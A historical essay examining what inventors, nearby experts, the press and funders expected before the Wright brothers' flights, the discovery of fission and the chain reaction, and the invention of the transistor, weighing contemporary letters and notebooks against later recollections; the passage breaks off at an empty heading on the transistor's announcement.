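The best-known evidence that flight surprised even its inventors is a speech Wilbur Wright gave on 5 November 1908, at a banquet the Aéro-Club de France held for the brothers. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* lists the banquet in its chronology. Wilbur admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". He said that being so wrong had shocked him so much that he had avoided predictions ever since. The remark is now cited in debates about artificial intelligence, including by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

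In another version, Wilbur told Orville on the train home from Kitty Hawk in August 1901 that man would not fly within a thousand years. Modern accounts often repeat this without a source. It probably came from Orville, the only other person in the conversation. The likely published source is Kelly's 1943 biography, since Orville corrected the manuscript. If so, he was recalling the remark 42 years later. Wilbur gave the fifty-year version himself, also from memory, but only seven years after the event.

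Letters from the time give a different impression. The brothers reached Dayton on Thursday 22 August 1901, and Wilbur wrote to Chanute that day. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), he explained that they had left because rain and unsuitable wind made staying a waste of time. He wrote that the last week had been "without very great results" and that the glider did not always turn towards its lower wing, which "completely upsets our theories". He thought it very doubtful that they would go back in October. The letter contains no forecast about human flight.

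Their sister, Katharine Wright, described the same homecoming to their father. She wrote that the brothers "haven't had much to say about flying" and talked only of how disagreeable Edward Huffaker had been. Huffaker was an assistant Chanute had sent to their camp. Their silence about flying may mean that they were discouraged, or that they were tired and annoyed with Huffaker.

Chanute then arranged for Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers. Wilbur accepted on 2 September, though he said he had too little time to prepare anything elaborate. In the speech on 18 September, four weeks after the train journey, he told the engineers that builders already knew how to make adequate wings and engines. Once someone learned to balance and steer, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date, so he could still have expected the work on balance to take decades.

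These documents don't disprove the remark. People say things to a brother on a train that they would not write to a distinguished engineer who has lent them instruments and taken an interest in their work. A speaker who has agreed to describe his experiments also has a reason to sound hopeful. The remark would have been understandable, since the glider had lifted badly and turned the wrong way. Chanute, who saw some of the same flights, was much more impressed than the brothers. This fits MacKenzie's idea that people slightly further from the work tend to be less uncertain about it.

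The letters make it unlikely that Wilbur firmly believed flight was fifty years away. At most, they are consistent with a low mood that had passed by mid-September, or that he was by then keeping to himself. One version of his remark gives fifty years and another gives a thousand, so at least one misreports him unless he said both. A researcher should therefore record the forecast as a recollection of an undated remark, and Wilbur's expected date in August 1901 as unknown.

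The brothers' decision to carry on doesn't show how likely they thought success was, either. They spent money on another glider in 1902, but they enjoyed the work for its own sake, so the reasoning about the lighting company's director applies here too. Orville told Kelly that if they had wanted to make money, they would have tried something "in which the chances for success were brighter". This suggests that he remembered the odds as poor, though he did not say how poor.

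### Disbelief after the event

Orville's telegram asked his father to inform the press, and Katharine telegraphed the news to Chanute the same day. In March 1904, according to extracts collected by Today in Science History, Chanute wrote that the Wrights seemed to have produced a successful flying machine. He had not seen it fly, but he accepted their report because he had known the brothers for years and had watched their gliders improve.

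Colonel John Capper, a British officer, changed his mind in a similar way. He visited the Wrights in 1904 while in the United States for the St. Louis exposition. On 2 December he told the Aeronautical Society that he would be "very much surprised" not to hear soon of a motor-driven glider in America, but said he was not free to give details. By then the brothers had been making powered flights for a year. Pritchard concludes from a letter Orville wrote in 1905 that Capper knew this very well. A historian who took Capper's words at face value would mistake a hint about something that had already happened for a forecast.

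People who had to rely on printed reports took longer. In March 1906 the editor of Scientific American asked Chanute to verify something he had written about the Wrights in a German magazine, and his reply appeared as *Chanute on the Wright Brothers' Achievement in Aerial Navigation* (1906). In May 1906, two and a half years after the Wrights first flew, Newcomb signed the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), a collection that reprinted his case against the flying machine.

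Some of this disbelief was reasonable. The brothers did not fly between 1905 and May 1908, so doubters could not go and watch them. Famous men with far more money had failed in public, and newspapers printed false stories about flying. On 1 May 1908, for example, a Virginia paper reported that the Wrights had flown ten miles out to sea and back, when they had not yet flown that year.

The US Army committed itself before the general public was convinced. It issued a specification in December 1907 and signed a contract with the Wrights on 10 February 1908, offering $25,000 for a machine that could carry two people. Critics said the War Department was acting foolishly. But the Army risked little money, because the machine had to pass its tests before the Wrights were paid, so the contract is better evidence of the brothers' confidence than of the Army's.

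Public opinion changed after people saw the machine fly. In May 1908 reporters watched from a distance as the brothers practised near Kitty Hawk, and on 23 May Scientific American wrote that there could be "no further doubt" of their ability to fly. On 8 August Wilbur flew for one minute and 45 seconds at Le Mans in France, before a large crowd that included many members of the Aéro-Club de France. Orville stayed up for more than an hour near Washington on 9 September, and Wilbur flew for an hour and a half in France on 21 September. The British War Office now took aeroplanes seriously enough to have its own specification, which it sent to Baden-Powell on 4 September when he offered to sell it a machine he was building.

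The slow spread of belief helps researchers, because a 1906 statement by someone who did not believe the Wrights is nearly as free of hindsight as one from 1902. Newcomb's later writings are a good example. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, contrasts the public's belief in rapid progress with the doubts Newcomb was still expressing in a magazine that September. His opinion had hardly changed in seven years, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated his doubts for effect in 1901.

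Three years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled that Newcomb had called the heavier-than-air machine a mechanical absurdity. In the words it quoted, Newcomb made a narrower claim, that men could never build a practicable machine to "fly long distances through the air". The flights of 1903 lasted less than a minute and did not contradict that claim. Wilbur's flight of 66 kilometres in September 1908 came much closer to doing so, and by 1911 Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York.

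## Nuclear fission and the chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear reactor in Chicago. Three separate surprises came in between, and people who foresaw one often missed the others.

The first surprise was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus into two large pieces, which two chemists in Berlin detected in December 1938. The second was that fission could sustain itself in a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases particles that split others. Physicists had good evidence for this by the spring of 1939, and Fermi proved it with a reactor on 2 December 1942. The third was that a nuclear weapon was practical. Most physicists doubted this in 1939, and those in Britain began to change their minds in the spring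 of 1940.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

The idea that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy was about thirty years old by 1933. *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh, 2012) describes how the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy became fascinated early on with an "atomic energy" present in every element. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects other scientists' guesses about when someone would release it. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought success was inevitable, though perhaps a century away. In 1924 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to travel to the moon first.

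In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium and split some of its nuclei. A Sunday newspaper announced that this might multiply the world's electrical power by 160, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Each split nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles). This is roughly 160 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 100,000 volts, so the newspaper had apparently counted only the energy of the protons that hit.

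Rutherford spoke about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called the transformation of atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for a source of power "was talking moonshine". The physics blog Backreaction reprints this report in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), along with a shorter one from *Nature* of 16 September, in which expectations of power from atoms are "the merest moonshine".

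Rutherford was right about the process he was judging, the bombardment of atoms with protons from a machine. In a 1936 lecture he said that only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carries one million electron volts, the machine uses 100 trillion electron volts for every 17 million released, a return of about one six-millionth of the energy.

Whether Rutherford also meant to rule out every other process depends on which version of his words is accurate. Badash and colleagues quote one in which he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The version in Today in Science History has no such limit. In Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors quote a much stronger statement from a 1939 biography of Rutherford, in which he said that nobody could control atomic energy for any commercial purpose and "we are not likely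 ever to be able to do so".

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately thought otherwise. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that people might release nuclear energy before they had learned to live in peace.

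Rutherford probably had a low opinion of the known methods of releasing atomic energy but an open mind about neutrons. He told an old friend in private that there was no cause for alarm and that he slept "quite soundly at nights". In January 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could produce them cheaply. Neutrons later made nuclear power possible, and he would hardly have drawn attention to them in a public lecture if he had been trying to hide the danger.

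Other scientists were divided in 1933. When American reporters asked for reactions, the physicist Isidor Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, was unsure whether efforts would eventually succeed but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

### Szilard's idea and his patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in London. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around Rutherford's objection. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, the number of neutrons could double at each step, reaching about a thousand after ten steps and about a million after twenty. The reaction would supply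 its own neutrons, so nobody would have to spend energy on firing new particles.

Szilard's account of the street crossing is a later recollection, but he also left records from the time. Starting on 12 March 1934, he filed British patent applications that described a neutron chain reaction and the need for a large enough mass of material. In a 1957 letter, he quoted a passage from the first application in which he had named uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to break up and release energy. He mentioned uranium because it was already known to give off alpha particles (helium nuclei), but beryllium was the element he expected to work.

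Szilard feared that a chain reaction could cause violent explosions, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949. The patent shows that he took the possibility seriously in 1934, but not how likely he thought it was, since secrecy would make sense even if he thought an explosion was unlikely.

Szilard found little support. He proposed a two-stage scheme to Rutherford, using alpha particles and protons, and later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements, which would have included uranium. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

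In public, leading physicists were, if anything, becoming more doubtful about practical nuclear energy. In 1935 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wrote that it could be no more than "a dream for idle moments". In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". One exception was the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, who predicted in his 1935 Nobel Prize speech that scientists would learn to cause explosive nuclear chain reactions.

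Szilard's candidate elements failed one by one. Beryllium had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong, and indium failed when he tested it in 1938. Szilard had worked harder on the chain reaction than anyone else, but he gave up on it and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists discovered fission in uranium, the element that would sustain a chain reaction.

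### Why nobody expected uranium to split

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. That year Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity. The products gave off electrons, and a nucleus that emits an electron turns into the next heavier element. Uranium was the heaviest element known, so the group seemed to have made new elements. Fermi thought it too early to claim the discovery, but the Italian press announced it anyway.

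In September 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack argued that Fermi's group had to rule out all the known elements before claiming a new one, and that they had ruled out only those fairly close to uranium. She also gave a good description of fission four years before its discovery, writing that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large fragments, which would be forms of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table.

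Scientists had reasons to pass over Noddack's suggestion. She offered no experiment and no explanation of how a single slow neutron could break a heavy nucleus apart. No one had seen a nuclear reaction eject anything heavier than an alpha particle. Her standing had also suffered because she and her colleagues had announced the discovery of element 43, which others could not reproduce. Emilio Segrè, a member of the Rome group, later recalled that she had sent them the article, so they did not miss it just because it appeared in a chemistry journal.

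Noddack's article is an exception to the conclusion of Badash and colleagues, who surveyed four decades of discussion and wrote that speculation about splitting heavy elements "seems to have been absent". But the article is hardly a forecast. Noddack raised the possibility to show that Fermi's proof was incomplete, and there is no sign that she thought it likely. She was well qualified to do the chemical tests but did not do them.

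For the next four years, specialists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify the products. By 1938 they had described as many as sixteen sources of radioactivity and attributed ten of them to elements beyond uranium. Some of the others appeared to be radium. Chemists usually isolated radium by collecting it together with barium, which behaves very similarly, and then separating the two. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann tried this in Berlin and found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium. The supposed radium was barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium.

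Hahn and Strassmann's paper, published on 6 January 1939, is excellent evidence of how surprised they were. They called their conclusion "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and allowed that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them. Lise Meitner, their former colleague, had escaped to Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus could stretch and break like a drop of liquid, releasing about 200 million electron volts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts.

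Frisch told Bohr about fission on 3 January. Bohr is said to have struck his forehead and said that they had all been fools and "ought to have seen that before". This may be an unusually fast case of hindsight bias, since Bohr had thought about heavy nuclei for years without foreseeing fission. Robert Oppenheimer's first response is more informative. According to the physicist Luis Alvarez, who brought him the news in Berkeley, Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out too. Alvarez's account is a later recollection, but it suggests that a first-rate theorist could still find fission implausible after others had observed it.

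### Fermi's ten per cent

Bohr carried the news across the Atlantic, and American physicists hurried into their laboratories to confirm it, as Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the news of fission to America*, describes. Fission on its own does not give a chain reaction, however. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them go on to split another nucleus. The reaction keeps going if

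ν × f ≥ 1.

If each fission releases an average of 2.5 neutrons (ν), which is about the correct value, at least 40% of them have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. In January 1939 nobody had measured ν, and it could have been zero. A physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington told Web of Stories many years later that this was still the unanswered question at the end of January.

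Szilard, who was now in New York, wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. He asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy and was working at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

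Szilard told this story to visitors around 1960 while his wife ran a tape recorder. It appeared in print in 1968, after both he and Fermi had died. The editors did not embellish it, since a transcript of the tape has almost the same words. The transcript is filed with an outline Szilard wrote for a book, *America 1938 through November 1940*, which covers the same weeks but does not mention the exchange. On the grading scale for sources, the story is a witness's recollection from about 21 years after the event.

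It is fairly clear that the conversation took place between the evening of 28 January, when Fermi was still at a conference in Washington, and 2 February, the date on the letter to Joliot that Szilard remembered writing afterwards. Other parts of Szilard's account are less reliable. He remembered hearing about fission in Princeton "early in January", but the news did not reach Princeton until the middle of the month.

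Szilard's letters from 1939 also differ from his recollections about what he believed. In his recollections, he "saw immediately" that the fragments must emit neutrons, and he told Rabi that this was very likely. In his letter to Joliot of 2 February, he treated the emission of neutrons as an open question. He hoped that there would be none, or "at least not sufficient" for a chain reaction. He also told Joliot that Fermi was in charge of the experiments at Columbia and might be the first to get reliable results.

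On 15 August 1939, Szilard wrote to the economist Alexander Sachs that in January he had realised there was "a remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium, and that he and his colleagues had had to act on it. In his later recollections, he attributed the same words to Fermi. Both men may have used them, or Szilard may have misattributed his own phrase to Fermi. Either way, the two seem to have disagreed less about the odds than about what to do. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it conservative to assume the worst.

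John Dunning, who worked with Fermi at Columbia, wrote in his laboratory notebook on 26 January that neutrons from fission would be "highly important" if they existed, because they could make the reaction sustain itself. The next day he recorded that the group had agreed to keep quiet about its results. So at least one of Fermi's colleagues took the possibility seriously before the conversation with Rabi.

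On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from uranium, and Fermi's group and Joliot's group found them independently. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, reports about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Published estimates that spring ranged from 2 to 3.5, so between 29% and 50% of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi then experimented with uranium in water and believed for a while that this mixture would work. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, found the mistake. If Szilard's recollection is right, Fermi had gone from putting the chance of a chain reaction at 10% to thinking it likely by about June.

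Fermi's 10% estimate implies a 90% chance that a chain reaction was impossible, because whether uranium can sustain one is a fixed fact of physics. Later writers have claimed that he was 90% confident it was impossible, but "confident" suggests that he had made up his mind, when he was preparing an experiment to find out. The 10% was also a rough translation of "remote possibility", which he gave because Rabi asked for a number, and it fits what people usually mean by such words.

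Fermi's 10% estimate was also narrow. It referred either to the emission of neutrons or to the whole chain reaction, and it is unclear which. He accepted fission and was not estimating the chance of a practical bomb. If he gave neutron emission a 10% chance and thought a chain reaction would follow half the time, his estimate for the chain reaction was 5%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, leaves out the neutrons and has Rabi ask whether chain reactions "were the real deal". A fair restatement would be that, according to Szilard, Fermi gave uranium about a 10% chance of sustaining a chain reaction before anyone had measured the neutrons.

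Szilard's later statements in 1939 varied with his audience. The letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum) describes a chain reaction in the immediate future as "almost certain" and powerful bombs as "much less certain". Two weeks later, he told Sachs that the experiments made a chain reaction "probable". On 26 October, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), he told the head of the government's new uranium committee that nobody could yet forecast the result "with any degree of assurance". A historian who had only the letter to Roosevelt would think Szilard was much surer than he was.

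### Bohr's doubts and the British reassessment

In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Because it is chemically identical to the common form, separating the two in quantity looked hopeless. In a discussion with colleagues at Princeton on 16 April, he argued that nobody could make a nuclear bomb, saying it "would take the entire efforts of a country."

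Bohr thought a bomb was physically possible, but he doubted that anyone could obtain the material for one. Two weeks later, at a meeting in Washington, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around. The United States eventually spent two billion dollars and built enormous factories to obtain the material. Bohr was roughly right about the effort required, but he did not expect a country to make it.

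Many others who looked into the question reached a similar view. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, told the US Navy in March that an explosive was worth investigating, though he thought the chance of success was small. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson thought a power source had an even chance of working and an explosive was far less likely to work. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, believed a bomb could not be made. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had Winston Churchill tell the air minister the same thing.

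Newspapers were much less restrained. In May the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. He wildly exaggerated the effect, but he was closer than Tizard to the truth about whether such a weapon could exist. The press had also predicted a new age of atomic power in 1932, so its enthusiasm in 1939 gave readers little reason to change their minds.

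Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, made the reassessment. In June 1939 Peierls had hesitated to publish a paper on the amount of material a chain reaction needs, but he went ahead because he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not work and that separating enough uranium-235 was improbable. In the spring of 1940, he and Frisch asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would require and concluded that it was a few kilograms rather than tons.

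This removed Bohr's main objection, since a country might manage to separate kilograms. The calculation used physics that other specialists knew, but anyone who assumed separation was hopeless had little reason to work out how much they would need to separate. The result revived British research, which was close to ending, and gave new energy to the slow American programme.

### When the papers stopped

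Szilard's campaign for secrecy succeeded too late to hide the basic facts. By March 1939 he and his friends had persuaded Fermi to delay publication, and on 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's group asking them to do the same. They replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had the story. In a letter that April, Joliot added that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the subject. The Americans then published as well, and their self-censorship took hold only in mid-1940.

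In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and hardly anything else about fission. The well-known American specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant secret work was under way, and urged the Soviet Union to start building a bomb.

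Flerov was right, and his letter records the inference as he made it. But specialists also stop publishing when they lose interest or move to other work, and many American physicists had gone to work on radar. Secrecy was more plausible because so many groups had been competing to publish on fission and had all gone quiet together. The Soviet government restarted its own research later in 1942, but it is hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British work.

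In late 1939 American physicists had already noticed that German journals also seemed to be restricting articles on fission. German officials were funding fission research for military purposes, but the researchers never got a reactor to work. Missing papers were therefore good evidence that a government was interested in fission, but not that it would succeed.

### What each group expected

The table gives the views on record at four dates. Most entries describe only one or two people.

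| Date | Inner circle | Adjacent experts | Press and public | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford: no power from proton beams. Lawrence: a matter of better aim | Rabi and two chemists: agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits | "Atom-Powered World Absurd", in a New York headline | Unknown |
| Mid-December 1938 | Szilard: about to give up on a chain reaction. Hahn and Strassmann: did not expect uranium to split | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards: atomic energy possible, but "unattainable practically" | Atomic destruction a familiar subject in novels | British Admiralty: held Szilard's patent, but its expectations are unknown |
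| Late April 1939 | Szilard: a bomb possible, and secrecy urgent. Bohr: possible in theory but not in practice | Thomson: even odds on power, much lower on an explosive | Stories of bombs that could destroy cities | US Navy: interested mainly in power for submarines. German officials: began securing uranium |
| November 1942 | Fermi's team: expected its reactor to work | Flerov, writing in April: secret work on fission abroad | Little public discussion, because of secrecy | US Army: already preparing sites for factories |

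Opinion changed most between the second and third dates. In December 1938 nobody knew that uranium split, so the inner circle was hardly better informed about fission than anyone else. Four months later, specialists agreed that uranium split and released neutrons, and they still disagreed mostly about engineering and money.

By 1942 Fermi's group had built dozens of experimental piles, stacks of graphite and uranium in which they measured how well neutrons multiplied. The results that summer indicated that a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, a member of the team, later wondered why Fermi had built the chain reaction when Szilard had invented it eight years earlier. The US Army chose sites for its factories before any pile had sustained a chain reaction, and when one did on 2 December, almost nobody inside the project was surprised.

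## The transistor, 1925 to 1952

A transistor is a piece of solid material that can amplify an electrical signal. Engineers had wanted a solid amplifier for more than twenty years before John Bardeen and Walter Brattain got one to work on 16 December 1947 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Fission, by contrast, had caught physicists unprepared. The surprise with the transistor was how important it became, and the evidence usually cited for that surprise is a short item on page 46 of the New York Times.

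### What a vacuum tube did

Radios, long-distance telephone lines and early electronic computers relied on vacuum tubes. Inside a tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, which cross a vacuum to a metal plate. A wire grid stands between the filament and the plate, and a small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the current reaching the plate. A faint telephone signal on the grid therefore produces a stronger copy at the plate.

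AT&T needed these amplifiers to open its first line across the United States in 1915, according to Hoddeson's *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*. By 1930 almost 200 people worked in Bell's vacuum-tube department. But tubes were large, expensive, fragile and often short-lived, and they used power just to keep their filaments hot. The telephone system also depended on relays, switches with moving metal contacts.

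A solid amplifier would need neither a vacuum nor a hot filament. The event threshold is a solid device with separate input and output circuits that amplifies signal power at speech frequencies. Several earlier devices met only part of this definition.

### Crystals and patents before the war

In September 1924 the American magazine *Radio News* announced that a crystal could now replace the vacuum tube. Oleg Losev, a young engineer at a Soviet government laboratory, had pressed a steel point against a crystal of the mineral zincite and made it generate radio waves. Engineers had studied such crystals as early as 1906, according to Radio News' *The Crystodyne Principle* (1924), but Losev was the first to find interesting uses for them.

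The magazine's editor, Gernsback (1924), wrote in *A Sensational Radio Invention* that it might take three to five years for crystals to be adopted in radio sets. He added that it might take "many years" to supersede the tube, "but we predict that such a time will come". He expected a small radio that ran on flashlight batteries. The first transistor radio to go on sale, the Regency TR-1, appeared in 1954, so he was right about the product but, by his three-to-five-year estimate, about 25 years too early. He also had a commercial reason to promote the crystal, since he sold magazines to people who experimented with crystals.

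Gernsback admitted that the metal point worked only on certain spots of the crystal and that a knock could put the set out of action. Losev's crystal also had only one contact, so its input and output were not separate.

Radio amateurs later forgot the episode. *The "Transistor"* (1948), an article in the amateur radio magazine QST, joked that the oscillating crystal had once belonged with sky hooks and striped paint, because nobody knew how to amplify a signal with a crystal. *Radio News* had described how to do it in 1924.

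The physicist Julius Lilienfeld came closer to the later design. He applied for a Canadian patent in October 1925 and an American one in October 1926. He proposed to control the current through a very thin film of copper sulphide with the electric field from a strip of aluminium foil. Bottom's *Invention of the Solid-State Amplifier* (1964) concluded from the patents alone that Lilienfeld had built and used amplifiers "identical in principle with the modern transistor". Hull, Haviland and colleagues objected in *Correspondence* (1964) that Lilienfeld's devices worked by a different principle, the field effect. IEEE-USA InSight reports that no one knows whether he ever built one.

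The German engineer Oskar Heil, working at Cambridge, applied for a patent on another field-effect device in March 1934, and Britain granted it in December 1935, according to The Register's *The Transistor's Real Inventor?* (2007). In 1938 Robert Pohl and Rudolf Hilsch in Göttingen made a three-electrode salt crystal that did amplify, but far too slowly for speech.

On 29 December 1939, William Shockley, a physicist at Bell, wrote in his notebook that it should be possible to replace vacuum tubes with semiconductors, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on December 29th*. Semiconductors, such as silicon and germanium, conduct electricity much less well than metals, and tiny amounts of impurity change how well they conduct. The entry is good evidence that Shockley thought a solid amplifier possible, but it gives no date by which he expected one.

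### Did Mervin Kelly plan it?

Many histories describe the transistor as the fulfilment of a plan that Mervin Kelly, Bell's director of research, had made before the war, but their versions differ. According to *Microelectronics*, Kelly challenged Shockley around 1936 to find a solid replacement for the telephone relay, and "could well have" mentioned the tube amplifier too. Hoddeson writes that Kelly "is said to have" taken an interest in a solid amplifier in the early 1930s. Shockley later credited "Kelly's stimulus to look for new devices useful in the telephone business", a remark quoted in the National Academies' *Mervin Joe Kelly*.

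All of these accounts are recollections or rest on them, and another suggests the opposite. Foster Nix, who joined the same small group as Shockley, remembered Kelly telling them, "You do whatever you please". Shockley's first work at Bell was on vacuum tubes.

People also had reasons to favor one version of the story. In August 1949 Bell's president, Oliver Buckley, wrote to the New York Times that directing inquiry from above was a sure way to defeat the scientific spirit. The version in which a free search for knowledge happened to produce the transistor supported his argument. Anyone writing a tribute to Kelly has a reason to describe a far-sighted plan instead.

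The dated records support the more modest claim that Shockley had the aim by the end of 1939. Kelly plausibly had the same aim in the 1930s, but this is undocumented. In January 1945 Bell authorised a group of physicists, chemists and metallurgists to do basic research on solids, and by April Shockley was proposing an amplifier. Published papers are a poor guide to what Bell's staff were thinking then, because managers sometimes held them back. In an interview for AIP's *Walter Brattain*, Brattain recalled that Buckley had stopped an article about his work on copper oxide.

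### The notebooks of 1947

Shockley's amplifier of 1945 used the same principle as Lilienfeld's. An electric field from a nearby plate was supposed to change the number of electrons that could carry current through a thin film. The amplifier failed, and in March 1946 Bardeen suggested that electrons had become trapped at the surface of the semiconductor and shielded the inside from the field.

Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, traced the next steps through the laboratory notebooks. On 17 November 1947 Brattain found that a liquid that conducts electricity could overcome the shielding. Four days later he and Bardeen had a device that amplified, but only at low frequencies. On 8 December they switched from silicon to germanium and got a power gain of 330, although the voltage had to be the opposite of what they expected.

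Brattain then tried to replace the liquid with a gold plate, which he thought a thin layer of oxide would insulate from the germanium. He had prepared it incorrectly, so the gold touched the germanium directly. On 15 December this device gave another result with the wrong sign. Bardeen suggested placing two contacts very close together. Brattain wrapped gold foil round the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil and pressed the two strips onto the germanium. The next day it amplified at frequencies up to 1,000 cycles a second.

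The current in this device consists largely of holes. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves through the material like a bubble in a liquid and behaves like a positive charge. The input contact releases holes into the germanium, and the output contact collects them. The two currents change by about the same amount, but the output current flows through a much higher resistance. Since power is current squared times resistance,

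power gain ≈ (change in output current / change in input current)² × (output resistance / input resistance).

QST printed figures of 10,000 ohms at the output and 100 ohms at the input. If the current changes by the same amount at both, the gain is 1² × (10,000/100), or 100.

Brattain wrote on 19 December that the effect seemed to be "due to the grid furnishing holes to the plate point". On 24 December, Bardeen compared one contact to a tube's cathode, which gives off the electrons, and the other to its plate. So they thought of the device as a solid version of a vacuum tube. Linda Hall Library's *Walter Brattain* quotes Brattain's entry on the 23 December demonstration to Bell's managers, in which he noted that people had spoken over the circuit and that the power gain was at least 18.

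These laboratory notebooks, like most, contain no forecast of what the device would be worth, so people's actions are better evidence of what they expected. Bell's patent attorneys started work within days of Christmas, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*, and Bell kept the invention secret for six months. Bardeen was angry with his wife for mentioning in a letter that he was working on semiconductors.

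The inventors still did not fully understand how their device worked. They thought nearly all the holes travelled along a thin layer at the surface of the germanium. On 18 February 1948 their colleague John Shive reported a transistor with its contacts on opposite faces of a thin wedge. It worked because holes travelled through the body of the germanium.

Shockley had already designed a transistor that needed charges to cross the material in this way. His junction transistor had three semiconductor layers and no delicate metal points, and it later became far more important than the original. He wrote the idea down at home on Friday 23 January and waited four days to get a witness to sign it. More than 25 years later, he said he would have driven over for a signature that day if he had appreciated the idea's impact. The delay fits his account, but he also told almost none of his colleagues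 for nearly a month. He may have been unsure of the physics or afraid that they would publish first.

### Near misses in Indiana and France

The germanium came from a wartime programme at Purdue University in Indiana, where physicists had developed it for radar. Early in 1947 a graduate student there, Ralph Bray, noticed that germanium near a metal point resisted strong pulses of current much less than theory predicted. The point was releasing holes into the germanium, the effect on which the transistor depends, but Bray did not realise this and could explain his results only after reading Bardeen and Brattain's paper. He told an interviewer in 1982 that his group had been "on the verge of it".

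That is a recollection, and hindsight could easily make a puzzling measurement look like a near miss. But the group's next step would have brought them very close to the transistor. At a physics meeting in New York in late January 1948, Bray's colleague Seymour Benzer suggested to Brattain that someone should put a second point down near the first. Brattain, who had done this six weeks earlier, remembered agreeing that it would be a good experiment and walking away. He told this story in 1974, so the exact words are uncertain.

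Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, also made an amplifier from germanium with two metal points. They applied for a patent in August 1948, after Bell's announcement, but Mataré later said they had seen the effect before hearing of Bell's work. If so, the transistor would probably have arrived within a year or so even without Bardeen and Brattain.

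### The announcement

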